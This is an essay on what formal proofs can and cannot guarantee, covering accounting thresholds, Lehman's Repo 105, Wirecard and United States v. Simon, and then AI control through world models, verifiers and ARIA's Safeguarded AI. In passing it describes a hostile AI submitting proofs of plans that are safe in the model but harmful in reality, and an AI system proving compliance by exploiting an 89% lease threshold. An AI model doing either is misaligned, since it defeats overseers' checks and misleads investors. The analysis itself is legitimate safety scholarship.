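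Anyone negotiating a lease could do this calculation. In a press release on a staff report, the SEC (2005), the American securities regulator, said that lease terms clustered near the thresholds without crossing them. Lawyers, banks and accountants made a business of designing leases to get whichever accounting treatment the client wanted. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the regulator estimated that American companies had about $1.25 trillion in future operating lease payments off their balance sheets.

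A proof that the 89% lease was an operating lease would have correctly applied the tests but not served their purpose, because under the same standard a lease should count as a purchase if it transferred substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership. The tests also depended on an estimate of the machine's life. If the machine were expected to last 18 years instead of 20, the same 14-year lease would cover 78% of its life and become a capital lease.

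The current American and international standards put most leases on the balance sheet, as a right to use the asset and a liability to pay for it. American guidance still includes the figures of 75% and 90% as one reasonable way to classify leases, but the classification now mainly affects how a company spreads the cost over time. The current standards also have a threshold, since companies may leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet.

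### A loan recorded as a sale

Other rules depend on a transaction's economic substance rather than a calculated threshold. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This works like a loan with the securities as collateral, even though it looks like a sale, and firms normally record it as a loan.

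A hypothetical investment bank has securities worth $400 billion, debts of $380 billion and equity of $20 billion. Its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 20, which investors think is too high. Just before the end of the quarter, it hands over securities worth $52.5 billion for $50 billion in cash, promises to buy them back the following week, and uses the cash to repay other debts. If it records the transaction as a sale, it removes the securities from its balance sheet and adds an asset of $2.5 billion for its right to get back securities worth more than the cash it received.

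| | Before | "Sale", before repaying debt | "Sale", after repaying debt | Recorded as a loan, after repaying debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | 400 | 347.5 | 347.5 | 400 |
| Cash | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Repurchase right | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Total assets** | 400 | 400 | 350 | 400 |
| Debt | 380 | 380 | 330 | 380 |
| Equity | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Leverage** | 20 | 20 | 17.5 | 20 |

The last two columns describe the same events, in which the bank has repaid 50 of its old debts and has to pay 50 next week to get its securities back. Every column balances. If the bank had promised its lenders to keep leverage below 18, an assistant that used the figures in the third column could prove that the bank had kept its promise. A week later the bank buys the securities back with newly borrowed money, and leverage returns to 20.

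Lehman Brothers did this on about the same scale before its collapse in September 2008. It called the transactions Repo 105 because it handed over at least 105 dollars of securities for every 100 dollars of cash, and it used this unusually large margin to justify treating them as sales. The version for shares, Repo 108, had a margin of 8%. Together they removed 38.6 billion dollars from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, 49.1 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2008 and 50.4 billion at the end of the second.

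Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply with ordinary repos, using the same securities and mostly the same lenders. Martin Kelly, its former global financial controller, later said there was "no substance to the transactions". Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to confirm that the transactions were true sales under American law. It relied instead on Linklaters' opinion under English law, and its American units sent their securities to London so that the unit there could carry out the transactions.

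The accounting standard at the time, SFAS 140, allowed a firm to record a sale if it had given up control of the securities. The securities had to be out of reach of the firm and its creditors even in bankruptcy, the buyer had to be free to sell or pledge them, and the firm could not keep effective control through an agreement to buy them back. A formalizer could write these conditions as three predicates and cite the English opinion for the first. But the third depends on what "effective control" means, and a margin of 5% was supposed to show that the firm had given it up.

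The examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy found enough evidence to support a claim that Lehman's reports were materially misleading, without deciding whether Repo 105 technically complied with SFAS 140. Lehman never disclosed the practice, and it stated in its accounts that it treated repos as loans. Repo 105 moved net leverage, a measure that leaves out some assets, by whole points, and in its working papers Lehman's auditor usually treated a change of 0.1 or more as material.

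### Forecasts in the accounts

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion and expects borrowers to default on 2% of it, with half of the defaulted amount lost. It should then set aside $10 million for losses. If the default rate turns out to be 4%, the right figure would have been $20 million. Lean can check both calculations, but the loan records don't determine the default rate.

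A more useful theorem would state that losses will be between 10 and 20 million *if* the default rate is between 2% and 4%. Accounting standards already encourage something similar. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/338* (2026) contains the latest changes to the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which listed companies in the European Union use. Companies have to disclose the assumptions that could force a material change in their figures within the next year. One suggested way is to show how sensitive the figures are to those assumptions.

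The same regulation requires managers to judge whether the company is a *going concern*, one that can stay in business. They must look at least twelve months ahead, and they may value assets on a going-concern basis unless they intend to close the company or have "no realistic alternative" to closing it. A program can check that the forecast covers twelve months, but whether an alternative is realistic depends on matters such as whether lenders will renew the company's loans, and "realistic" has the same open texture as "reasonable".

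*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026), the most extensive formal work on finance, contains 804 results in 13 areas. It does not cover accounting standards, but it includes the mathematics that banks use to price options. Companies often have to report options at fair value, which they estimate with a model when there is no market price. A Lean proof can establish that a price follows from a model, but companies still have to choose the model and estimate future volatility. The library also includes a rating of how closely each Lean statement matches the mathematical claim it stands for, and a description of what each statement leaves out. A formalization of an accounting standard would benefit from the same practice.

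### Wirecard's missing cash

Even cash, which may seem to need no estimate, can be misreported. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard announced that its auditor, Ernst & Young, could not confirm the location of about 1.9 billion euros that should have been in trust accounts (Thomson, 2020, *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing*). There was evidence that someone had supplied false confirmations of the balances. Two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI, then said that Wirecard was not a client, according to Fortune (2020). Four days after its first announcement, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist. The news site Rappler put the missing sum at a quarter of the company's balance sheet.

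No check of the ledger could have revealed the missing money, because a bookkeeper can debit cash and credit revenue for invented sales and the books will still balance. In Lean, that money would be another typed-in definition, like the available capital in the trade example.

People found the problem by looking for evidence outside Wirecard's books. In April 2020 the accounting firm KPMG finished a six-month special audit and reported that it could not confirm 1 billion euros in accounts managed by a trustee. It also could not trace the transactions behind most of the profits Wirecard had reported for 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *Wirecard shares plummet as it announces €1.9bn of missing cash*.

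Gould, whose employer Circit sells software to auditors, suggests that financial data should come directly from banks in a standard format. This would have helped in Wirecard's case, because false documents could not have replaced the banks' own records. If a bank signed its statements digitally, a formal checker could verify the signature. The proof would then depend on the signing key belonging to the bank and on the bank keeping honest records, which is much safer than relying on Wirecard to keep honest ones.

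Some assets exist only as entries in a ledger. *Money grows on (proof-)trees* (2021) formalizes FA1.2, a standard for digital tokens on the Tezos blockchain, in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). Someone who owns 100 such tokens has an entry for 100 on the blockchain, and there is no separate asset to check, so proofs can establish much more about the balance. If a company promises to exchange each token for a euro, however, the euros are held outside the blockchain, and proofs about the ledger cannot show that they exist. Even for this fairly simple standard, the formal version accompanies the English text and does not replace it.

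### When following the rules is misleading

Accounts can also mislead when every figure is correct and every specific rule has been followed. Applying the international standards, with extra disclosure where necessary, is presumed to give a fair presentation, and does so "in virtually all circumstances". But in "extremely rare circumstances", following a requirement would be so misleading that it would defeat the purpose of the accounts. Unless local law or regulation forbids it, the standards then require the company to depart from the requirement and explain what it did, why, and how this changed the figures. If departures are forbidden, the company follows the rule but discloses the adjustments it thinks a fair presentation would need.

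This provision, often called the fair-presentation override, was for years in paragraphs 15 to 24 of the standard IAS 1. According to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 for financial years that start in 2027 or later, and companies may switch early. The override moves to paragraphs 6A to 6J of IAS 8.

In default logic, the override would be an exception that takes priority over all the other rules. Its condition is a judgment about whether readers would be misled, so a proof that a company met every other requirement would show compliance only with the extra premise that none of those requirements is misleading in this case. The theorem about wills needed a similar premise in Elmer Palmer's case.

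The standard makes this premise easier to defend by presuming that a rule is not so misleading if other companies in similar circumstances follow it. Companies also seem to need the override very seldom. The IFRS Interpretations Committee considered in *Fair Presentation and Compliance with IFRS Accounting Standards* (2026) whether a company that departs from a requirement still has to present its accounts fairly. It found that the situation arises infrequently and did not start a project to clarify the rules. The company probably does have to present its accounts fairly, because it must disclose that its managers have concluded that they are fair. For an ordinary company, then, proof that it complied with the specific rules would be strong evidence of fair presentation, if the facts and estimates were right.

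American auditors also report whether accounts are presented "fairly", in conformity with generally accepted accounting principles. Burton (1975) described a dispute among accountants over whether "fairly" adds anything to conformity with those principles. A few years earlier, a court had dealt with a similar question in a criminal case.

### United States v. Simon

Carl Simon, Robert Kaiser and Melvin Fishman audited Continental Vending Machine Corporation. Its president, Harold Roth, also ran an affiliated company, Valley. Continental lent money to Valley, Valley lent it to Roth, and Roth used it to finance stock market dealings. When the auditors approved the 1962 accounts in February 1963, Valley owed Continental about $3.9 million and could not repay it because Roth could not repay Valley. Roth and members of his family had pledged securities as collateral.

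A footnote in the accounts stated that the debt, less what Continental owed Valley, was secured by "certain marketable securities" worth more than this net amount. The auditors valued the securities at 2,978,000 dollars, and Continental owed Valley 1,029,475. So the claim was that

3,900,000 − 1,029,475 = 2,870,525 < 2,978,000,

which Lean would accept immediately. But Continental was not entitled to subtract its own debt, because Valley had pledged Continental's notes to two banks. The collateral was therefore 922,000 dollars short. About 80% of it also consisted of Continental's own shares and convertible bonds, which would lose their value if Continental got into trouble. Five days after Continental mailed out the accounts, the collateral was worth only 395,000 dollars, and bankruptcy soon followed. The footnote did not mention that Continental's money had gone to its president.

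At the trial, eight leading accountants testified for the defense. They said that, apart from the mistaken subtraction, the footnote was consistent with accounting principles, and that those principles did not require the auditors to reveal what the collateral was or what Roth had done with the money. The defendants asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accounts were unfair *according to those principles*. The judge refused, and told the jury that compliance with them was evidence that "may be very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive". The jury convicted all three defendants.

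The appeals court upheld the convictions. Friendly (1969), in *United States v. Simon*, wrote that accounting principles guide accountants "in the usual case", where they have no reason to doubt that a company is honestly run. Zave and Jackson would call honest management a domain assumption of the accounting rules. The auditors knew this assumption was false, so following the rules was not enough.

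The decision's reach is limited because the prosecution had to prove that the auditors knew the accounts were misleading. An honest mistake would not have been a crime. Friendly also stressed that the expert witnesses had relied on professional judgment and could not point to specific rules. An auditor who could cite an explicit rule might have a better defense, and a formal proof could help show that the rule applied. But the court did not treat even the agreement of eight eminent accountants as conclusive on whether the accounts were fair.

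### Rules, principles and cheap checks

After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress asked whether American standards relied too much on detailed rules. In a 2003 study, SEC staff concluded that exact thresholds can serve as a "roadmap" for complying with the letter of a standard while defeating its purpose. For example, a company that acquired 90% of another through an exchange of shares could use a method called pooling of interests if it met eleven other criteria, but at 89% it had to use a different method. Giving an employee a single share of restricted stock at the wrong time could also change which method applied.

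Some argue that thresholds make companies easier to compare. The staff called this comparability "illusory", because two nearly identical transactions can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. They also argued that detailed rules still require judgment, because accountants have to work out which of many exceptions applies.

The staff did not want to replace rules with broad principles alone, because without enough guidance companies would treat similar transactions differently, and regulators and investors would challenge more of their decisions afterward. The study recommended standards that state their objective, give enough detail for companies to apply them, and avoid exceptions and percentage tests. The American standard setter agreed, according to IAS Plus' *FASB response on principles-based accounting* (2004).

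The staff admitted that the costs and benefits were extremely hard to measure and that nobody could test the change directly before making it. The later report on leases gives better evidence of how companies respond to thresholds, because it describes what they did, but it does not show that broader principles would have produced more honest accounts. Thresholds make it easy for a proof-gated assistant to prove compliance while avoiding a rule's purpose. For example, an AI system told to find a lease that provably stays off the balance sheet would have found the one at 89%.

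Gould makes a good case for automating routine checks, but some of the proposed rules need exceptions. Gould would have software classify money owed by customers and others as a current asset, meaning one the company expects to turn into cash soon. But Continental's accounts listed $1.4 million of Valley's debt as noncurrent because Valley had replaced it with long-term notes. Gould also suggests that a lease liability should automatically lead to a lease disclosure. Under IFRS 18, however, a company may omit a required disclosure if the information is not material, so someone has to judge whether it could influence investors.

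With exceptions like these built in, simple checks could have raised useful warnings even in the hardest cases. Continental's balance sheet listed separately what Valley owed Continental and what Continental owed Valley, but the footnote subtracted one from the other. A program could have flagged the difference without knowing anything about Roth. Lehman stated in its accounts that it treated repos as loans, but in its internal records it treated up to $50 billion of them as sales. A program with access to both could have found the contradiction without deciding whether Repo 105 was really a loan.

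## A proof about a model and safety in the world

An auditor can check a cash balance by asking the bank, but a claim of physical safety is harder to check because it is mostly about the future, for example that a drone will stay out of an airport or that a bridge will stand. Any proof of such a claim depends on domain assumptions about how the world will behave. Philosophers and computer scientists argued in the 1980s about how much such a proof is worth, and proposals to use proofs to control powerful AI systems have revived the dispute.

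### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, radar signals reflected by the rising moon caused the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, to report a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof that the station's program was correct would have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but people write both using the same model of the world. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so it would have been missing from the specification too. Smith wanted to call what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Logicians have a precise theory of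 how programs relate to models, but Smith knew of none for how models relate to the world.

Every model leaves things out, because a complete one would be unusable. But actions take place in the real world, which includes what the model omits. For example, traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal often miss bicycles.

James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, put the point more strongly. Algorithms are logical structures, so people can prove things about them, but a running program is a physical process. A completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform was therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". The general argument goes roughly like this:

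1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from assumptions.
2. A conclusion about what will happen in the world needs at least one assumption about how the world behaves.
3. Only observation can support such an assumption, and observation never makes it certain.
4. So no proof can make a physical outcome certain.

In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that verifying a running program is impossible. If the specification is trivially true, such as "the alarm sounds or it doesn't", one line of logic proves that any program on any hardware meets it. This is an exception to the second step, but such a specification doesn't protect anyone because it allows any behaviour.

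Ten computer scientists responded much more angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. They complained that Fetzer attacked a straw man, since researchers did not promise absolute guarantees, and that he misunderstood the role of mathematics in engineering. Engineers always calculate with models of beams, circuits or aircraft. If the gap between model and world were a reason to give up program verification, it would also be a reason to give up structural calculations.

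Fetzer replied that the article had never called verification useless, but had warned against pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. Both sides accepted that verification can't guarantee performance, but they disagreed about whether anyone had claimed it could. Fetzer said that two pioneers of the field, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had. Mavani's "unimpeachable safety certificate" for a bridge is a more recent example. Nancy Leveson, who signed the angry letter, later took a position very close to Smith's. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

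### Guaranteed safe AI

Smith considered a proof "at best added insurance, not a replacement, for real life experience". But with some systems, we can't safely get that experience. Smith's example was software for missile defense, which nobody could test in a real nuclear war. People who want proofs for powerful AI systems similarly worry that the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

Testing also gives weaker guarantees than it seems to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure, and the result would hold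 after the test only if other drivers kept behaving as they did during it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability of harm under that model.

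Here is a toy version for a drone that must stay out of an airport:

```
theorem stays_out (gap move wind : Int) (start : 0 < gap)
    (control : (35 < gap ∧ move ≤ 20) ∨ move ≤ -20)
    (weather : wind ≤ 15) : 0 < gap - move - wind := by
  omega
```

The drone starts `gap` meters outside the airport's boundary. In one second it flies `move` meters toward the boundary, or away from it if `move` is negative, and the wind pushes it another `wind` meters closer. The assumption `control` describes the drone's software, which lets it approach at up to 20 meters per second while it is more than 35 meters away and otherwise makes it retreat at 20 meters per second. The theorem's conclusion is that the drone is still outside the boundary after one second. Applying the theorem to each second in turn covers the whole flight, as long as the assumptions keep holding.

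The world model consists of the formula `gap - move - wind` and the limit on the wind. The specification is that the gap stays above zero, and Lean is the verifier. Someone can measure the wind, but the model also has a mistake that isn't listed among the assumptions: in the model, the drone can reverse instantly. A real drone 36 meters from the boundary can fly 20 meters closer while the wind pushes it another 15. It then has one meter left and must slow down before it can turn back, so it enters the airport even though the theorem is valid.

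Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Simulators that an AI system has learned and nobody can inspect rank near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. The researchers rank safety specifications in a similar way, with one that encodes everything humans might want in every context at the top.

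### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest case for this approach. They want to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, even if it is hostile and much smarter than its makers. Such a system could fool a human reviewer, but it couldn't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. They would therefore build "provable contracts" into hardware. Secure hardware would have to check a proof of safety before a drone could fly, a DNA synthesizer could print or a computer chip could run a program.

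As with Mavani's assistant, nobody has to trust the system that writes the proof. But a hostile AI could look for a plan that is safe in the model but harmful in reality, and submit it with a valid proof. The better the AI is at finding such plans, the more accurate the model has to be.

One of their examples shows how little a specification may cover. They write that it is quite easy to formally specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent unauthorized launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system with that code could still have met such a specification.

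Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) points out that nobody has such a guarantee about physical outcomes for any engineered system. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they verified only that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If those figures applied to a new mission and the risks simply added up, perfect software would reduce its chance of failure from 50% to about 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee.

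Dickson also interprets advocates as promising a failure rate of zero. That reading fits some of what Tegmark and Omohundro write better than it fits Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows bounds on probability.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects that with a world model "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

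Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This helps only with the beliefs that the model includes. The drone's model states a limit on wind, so engineers can fit a gauge and have the drone land when the wind gets too strong. But the model omits the time the drone takes to turn around, so nobody would think to measure it.

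### Whether known physics is enough

A world model derived from the laws of physics would match reality as reliably as those laws do. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that this is reliable enough, because a proof of safety might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised".

This objection is fairly weak for ordinary machines. Physicists have tested current theories at energies of up to about 100 billion electron volts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten electron volts, and any new theory would have to agree with those tests. Dalrymple and colleagues would also have the specification require the system to stay within the range where the theories are known to be accurate.

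Getting from the laws of physics to a prediction is much harder. A verifier also needs to know the initial state of the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because this depends on facts about human cells. Dickson gives two examples of the scale involved. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain, and at that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

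These figures matter most for Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesizer, which would need a proof that its product is safe. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. According to a critical comment published with Dickson's article, this criticism addresses the wrong proposal, because a synthesizer could instead be provably unable to make specific pathogens. That is much more realistic, since a program can check that an order contains nothing on a list of dangerous sequences, and a proof can show that the program always does this.

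The requirement that nobody makes anything harmful then depends on assuming that the list includes everything harmful. A newly designed virus would not be on it. Customers can also join short pieces after delivery, and Dickson cites a paper on building an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic fragments. The proof would still be useful for stopping someone from ordering a known virus.

### Systems designed for verification

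No program can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, because the halting problem is unsolvable. Computer scientists sometimes raise this as an objection to formal verification, but it matters little if engineers can choose what to build. They can write software with its proof in mind and reject any design they can't verify.

Today's AI systems are a poor fit for this approach, because they consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Hatfield-Dodds considers them completely intractable for formal verification. A proof can't treat those numbers as ordinary real numbers, because computers round them. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, and expect that the powerful AI systems people eventually rely on will mostly not be neural networks. Instead, neural networks would discover methods, which other tools would turn into ordinary programs with proofs. In the talk *Provably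 Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success of this kind. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted its method as a Python program, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove the method correct for all numbers.

Unlike addition, recognizing a pedestrian has no exact definition. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs will ever match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so developers who insisted on explicit programs would lose to competitors who used machine learning.

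The case for verifying ordinary software has become much stronger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. An American military research program had already put verified software, including the seL4 operating-system core, on real vehicles such as a manned helicopter, where it withstood sustained hacking attempts. This result applies to a physical machine, but it concerns only resistance to hacking, and helicopters can crash for many other reasons.

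In 2024, Dickson granted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help little with models and specifications before superintelligence arrived. The first prediction has clearly come true. Anthropic's result doesn't test the second, because a library's compiled code is already precisely defined and nobody had to build a model of human biology.

### Bounds in place of predictions

The drone theorem covers every wind up to 15 meters per second, steady or gusting, so it doesn't require an accurate weather model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for people, who are too complex to predict. The world model specifies a set of actions a person might take, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every action in the set.

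This is probably the best answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model, but it reduces performance. If the wind can reach 25 meters per second, it can push a drone that retreats at 20 back toward what it is retreating from, and `omega` fails because the theorem is false. The designers then need a faster drone, or a rule that it stays on the ground in strong winds. In traffic, wide enough bounds make safety impossible. If other drivers may do anything their cars can do, nobody can prove even a parked car safe, because someone could ram it. The designers have to exclude some behavior as too unlikely, and that choice depends on evidence about drivers.

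Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the complexity objection by arguing that an AI system can take over the world only if it can make complicated plans that work, so a world in which AI is that dangerous must be predictable enough to model. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, and may choose one whose results are easy to foresee, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan the system is allowed to carry out. An AI system could also predict people well without anyone being able to extract a model that humans can check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behavior could be both easy to understand and highly accurate.

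### How to word a probabilistic guarantee

When designers can't exclude an event, they can try to show that it is rare. Suppose someone has proved that a system is safe for *n* steps according to the world model, and the chance that the model fails at any given step, if it has held until then, is at most ε. By the formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the system is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

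(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the drone, a step is one second. If the wind exceeds the limit in at most one second out of a million, and nothing else is wrong with the model, the guarantee looks like this:

| Time in the air | Steps | Probability of staying out is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 100 hours | 360,000 | 69.8% |
| 1,000 hours | 3,600,000 | 2.7% |

The true probability may be much higher, since a strong gust does no harm when the drone is far away or the wind is blowing the other way. But a regulator who wants a guarantee of 99% for 1,000 hours would need ε to be below about 2.8 in a billion. Even if every second were independent, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 34 years of measurements with no gust above the limit.

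An accurate certificate would therefore read something like this: "If the drone moves as the model describes, and the chance of wind above 15 meters per second is at most one in a million in each second of the flight, then the drone stays outside the airport for an hour with a probability of at least 99.6%." The one-in-a-million figure has to come from weather records and hold for the flight in question. An average over a whole year would be far too optimistic for a stormy afternoon and useless against an attacker who waits for a storm.

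### What Gödel's completeness theorem adds

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that if no proof of safety exists, hostile AI systems will very probably find a weakness and exploit it. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, proved in 1929, seems to support them. It is different from his more famous incompleteness theorems and applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". If a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. So if a statement can't be proved, some structure satisfies the axioms but makes the statement false.

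Such a structure can show designers which assumptions they left out. If they forget the assumption `weather`, no proof exists, because there is a counterexample in which the drone starts one meter away, retreats at full speed and meets a wind of 30 meters per second.

But the theorem only provides proofs of what follows from the axioms, whether or not the axioms are true. Once `weather` is restored, a proof exists no matter how hard the wind blows at the actual airport.

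A missing proof doesn't always indicate a real weakness either. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some facts unproved, including the fact that certain programs never reach a forbidden state. The completeness theorem then yields a structure satisfying the axioms in which such a program does reach that state, but only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number, so no attacker could ever exploit it. Such programs are mostly curiosities. In practice, a missing proof more often means that the design has a flaw, someone forgot an assumption, or nobody has searched for long enough, since there is no limit on how long a proof may be.

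### Safeguarded AI changes direction

Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice with a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, designed and first directed it. The program was supposed to show that AI could work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for letting powerful AI act only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees.

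In November 2025 the agency canceled the part of the program meant to develop specialized AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the abilities needed anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that part to open-source tools for modeling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its main application. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

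Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. The official reasons for the changes do not include the physical world proving too hard to model, and physical systems remain a later goal. Still, the program has moved to the field where Dickson's objections are weakest, because a formal model of software can be very close to the software itself.

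The new plan also makes the critics' concerns central. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. The program is funding ways to help them, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also calls for monitors that check whether a running system's observations still fit its world model. According to the plan, the goal for scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", as Smith recommended for programs in 1985.

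Ammann also lists as unsolved Dickson's question of how the recipient of a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them. The buyer of a DNA synthesizer could check every line of its proof and still not know whether the factory built the machine that the proof describes. Ammann hopes to adapt existing methods from cryptography and supply-chain security. These may work well for software, where a digital signature can show that a file is the one somebody verified. Steel and concrete have no such signature, so someone has to inspect them and keep inspecting them as they age.

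## Bridge design codes and bridges that stand

Bridges are one of the better candidates for Mavani's proposal because engineers already express much of what keeps a bridge standing as inequalities. A design code is a collection of such inequalities, with rules for choosing the numbers in them. European engineers follow the Eurocodes, and American engineers follow specifications from AASHTO, an association of state transportation departments.

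Both codes are based on *limit states*, conditions beyond which a structure no longer performs as intended. For example, a girder may break, or a footbridge may shake so much that people won't use it. For each limit state, the engineer compares the effect of the loads with what the structure can resist or tolerate.

### One check on one girder

In a simple example, a girder spans 20 meters and rests freely on a support at each end. The bridge's own weight puts a permanent load of 30 kilonewtons per meter on the girder, roughly the weight of three tonnes, and traffic can add up to another 20 kilonewtons per meter. These loads bend the girder most in the middle. Engineers measure bending by the *moment*, a force multiplied by the distance at which it acts.

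Call the load per meter *w* and the span *L*. Each support pushes up with half the total load, *wL*/2, at a distance of *L*/2 from the middle. The load on that half of the girder pushes down with the same force, but at an average distance of *L*/4. The moment in the middle is therefore

*wL*/2 × *L*/2 − *wL*/2 × *L*/4 = *wL*²/8.

Real loads can turn out heavier than expected, so the engineer first multiplies them by safety factors, here 1.35 for both. That gives a design load of 1.35 × (30 + 20) = 67.5 kilonewtons per meter and a design moment of 67.5 × 20² / 8 = 3,375 kilonewton-meters (kNm). If the girder can resist 3,600 kNm, it passes. In Lean, with both sides multiplied by 800 to avoid fractions:

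```
def BendingOK (permanent traffic span resistance : Nat) : Prop :=
  135 * (permanent + traffic) * (span * span) ≤ 800 * resistance

theorem beam_ok : BendingOK 30 20 20 3600 := by
  unfold BendingOK
  omega
```

Now suppose that the contractor pours 15 centimeters too much concrete on the 4-meter-wide strip of deck that the girder carries. The permanent load is then about 45 kilonewtons per meter instead of 30. With the true load, the code requires a resistance of 87.75 × 20² / 8 = 4,387.5 kNm, which is 22% more than the girder has. Lean can prove that as well:

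```
example : ¬ BendingOK 45 20 20 3600 := by
  unfold BendingOK
  omega
```

The theorem `beam_ok` is still true, because it is about the number 30.

The girder would probably not fall down. Without the safety factors, the loads produce a moment of 65 × 20² / 8 = 3,250 kNm, which is less than the girder's resistance of 3,600. But the girder can now carry only 27 kilonewtons per meter of traffic before reaching that resistance, down from 42 at its intended weight. The extra concrete has used up most of the reserve that the code provides for overloaded trucks and other surprises.

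As with the trade limit, a better theorem states what it needs:

```
theorem beam_ok_if (permanent : Nat) (h : permanent ≤ 33) :
    BendingOK permanent 20 20 3600 := by
  unfold BendingOK
  omega
```

From this version, a site inspector can see that the permanent load must not exceed 33 kilonewtons per meter. Resurfacing the road with an extra 3 centimeters of asphalt would bring the load roughly to that limit. But the inspector would have to read the definition of `BendingOK` to find the other assumptions, for example that the girder rests freely on its supports and the load is spread evenly. Bending in the middle is also only one limit state, and the engineer has to check the ends of the girder, the joints, the bearings, the foundations and the gradual growth of cracks under repeated loads as well.

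### What the safety factors aim for

A girder that passes the check can still fail, and the people who write design codes accept this. They aim for a small probability of failure, which they usually express as a *reliability index*, β. JCSS's *Reliability*, a chapter of a model code by an international committee on structural safety, defines it as

β = −Φ⁻¹(*P*),

where *P* is the probability of failure and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(−2), for example, is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations below its average. For ordinary structures, the Eurocodes aim for β = 3.8 over 50 years. That makes *P* = Φ(−3.8), or about 0.00007, which is 1 in 14,000.

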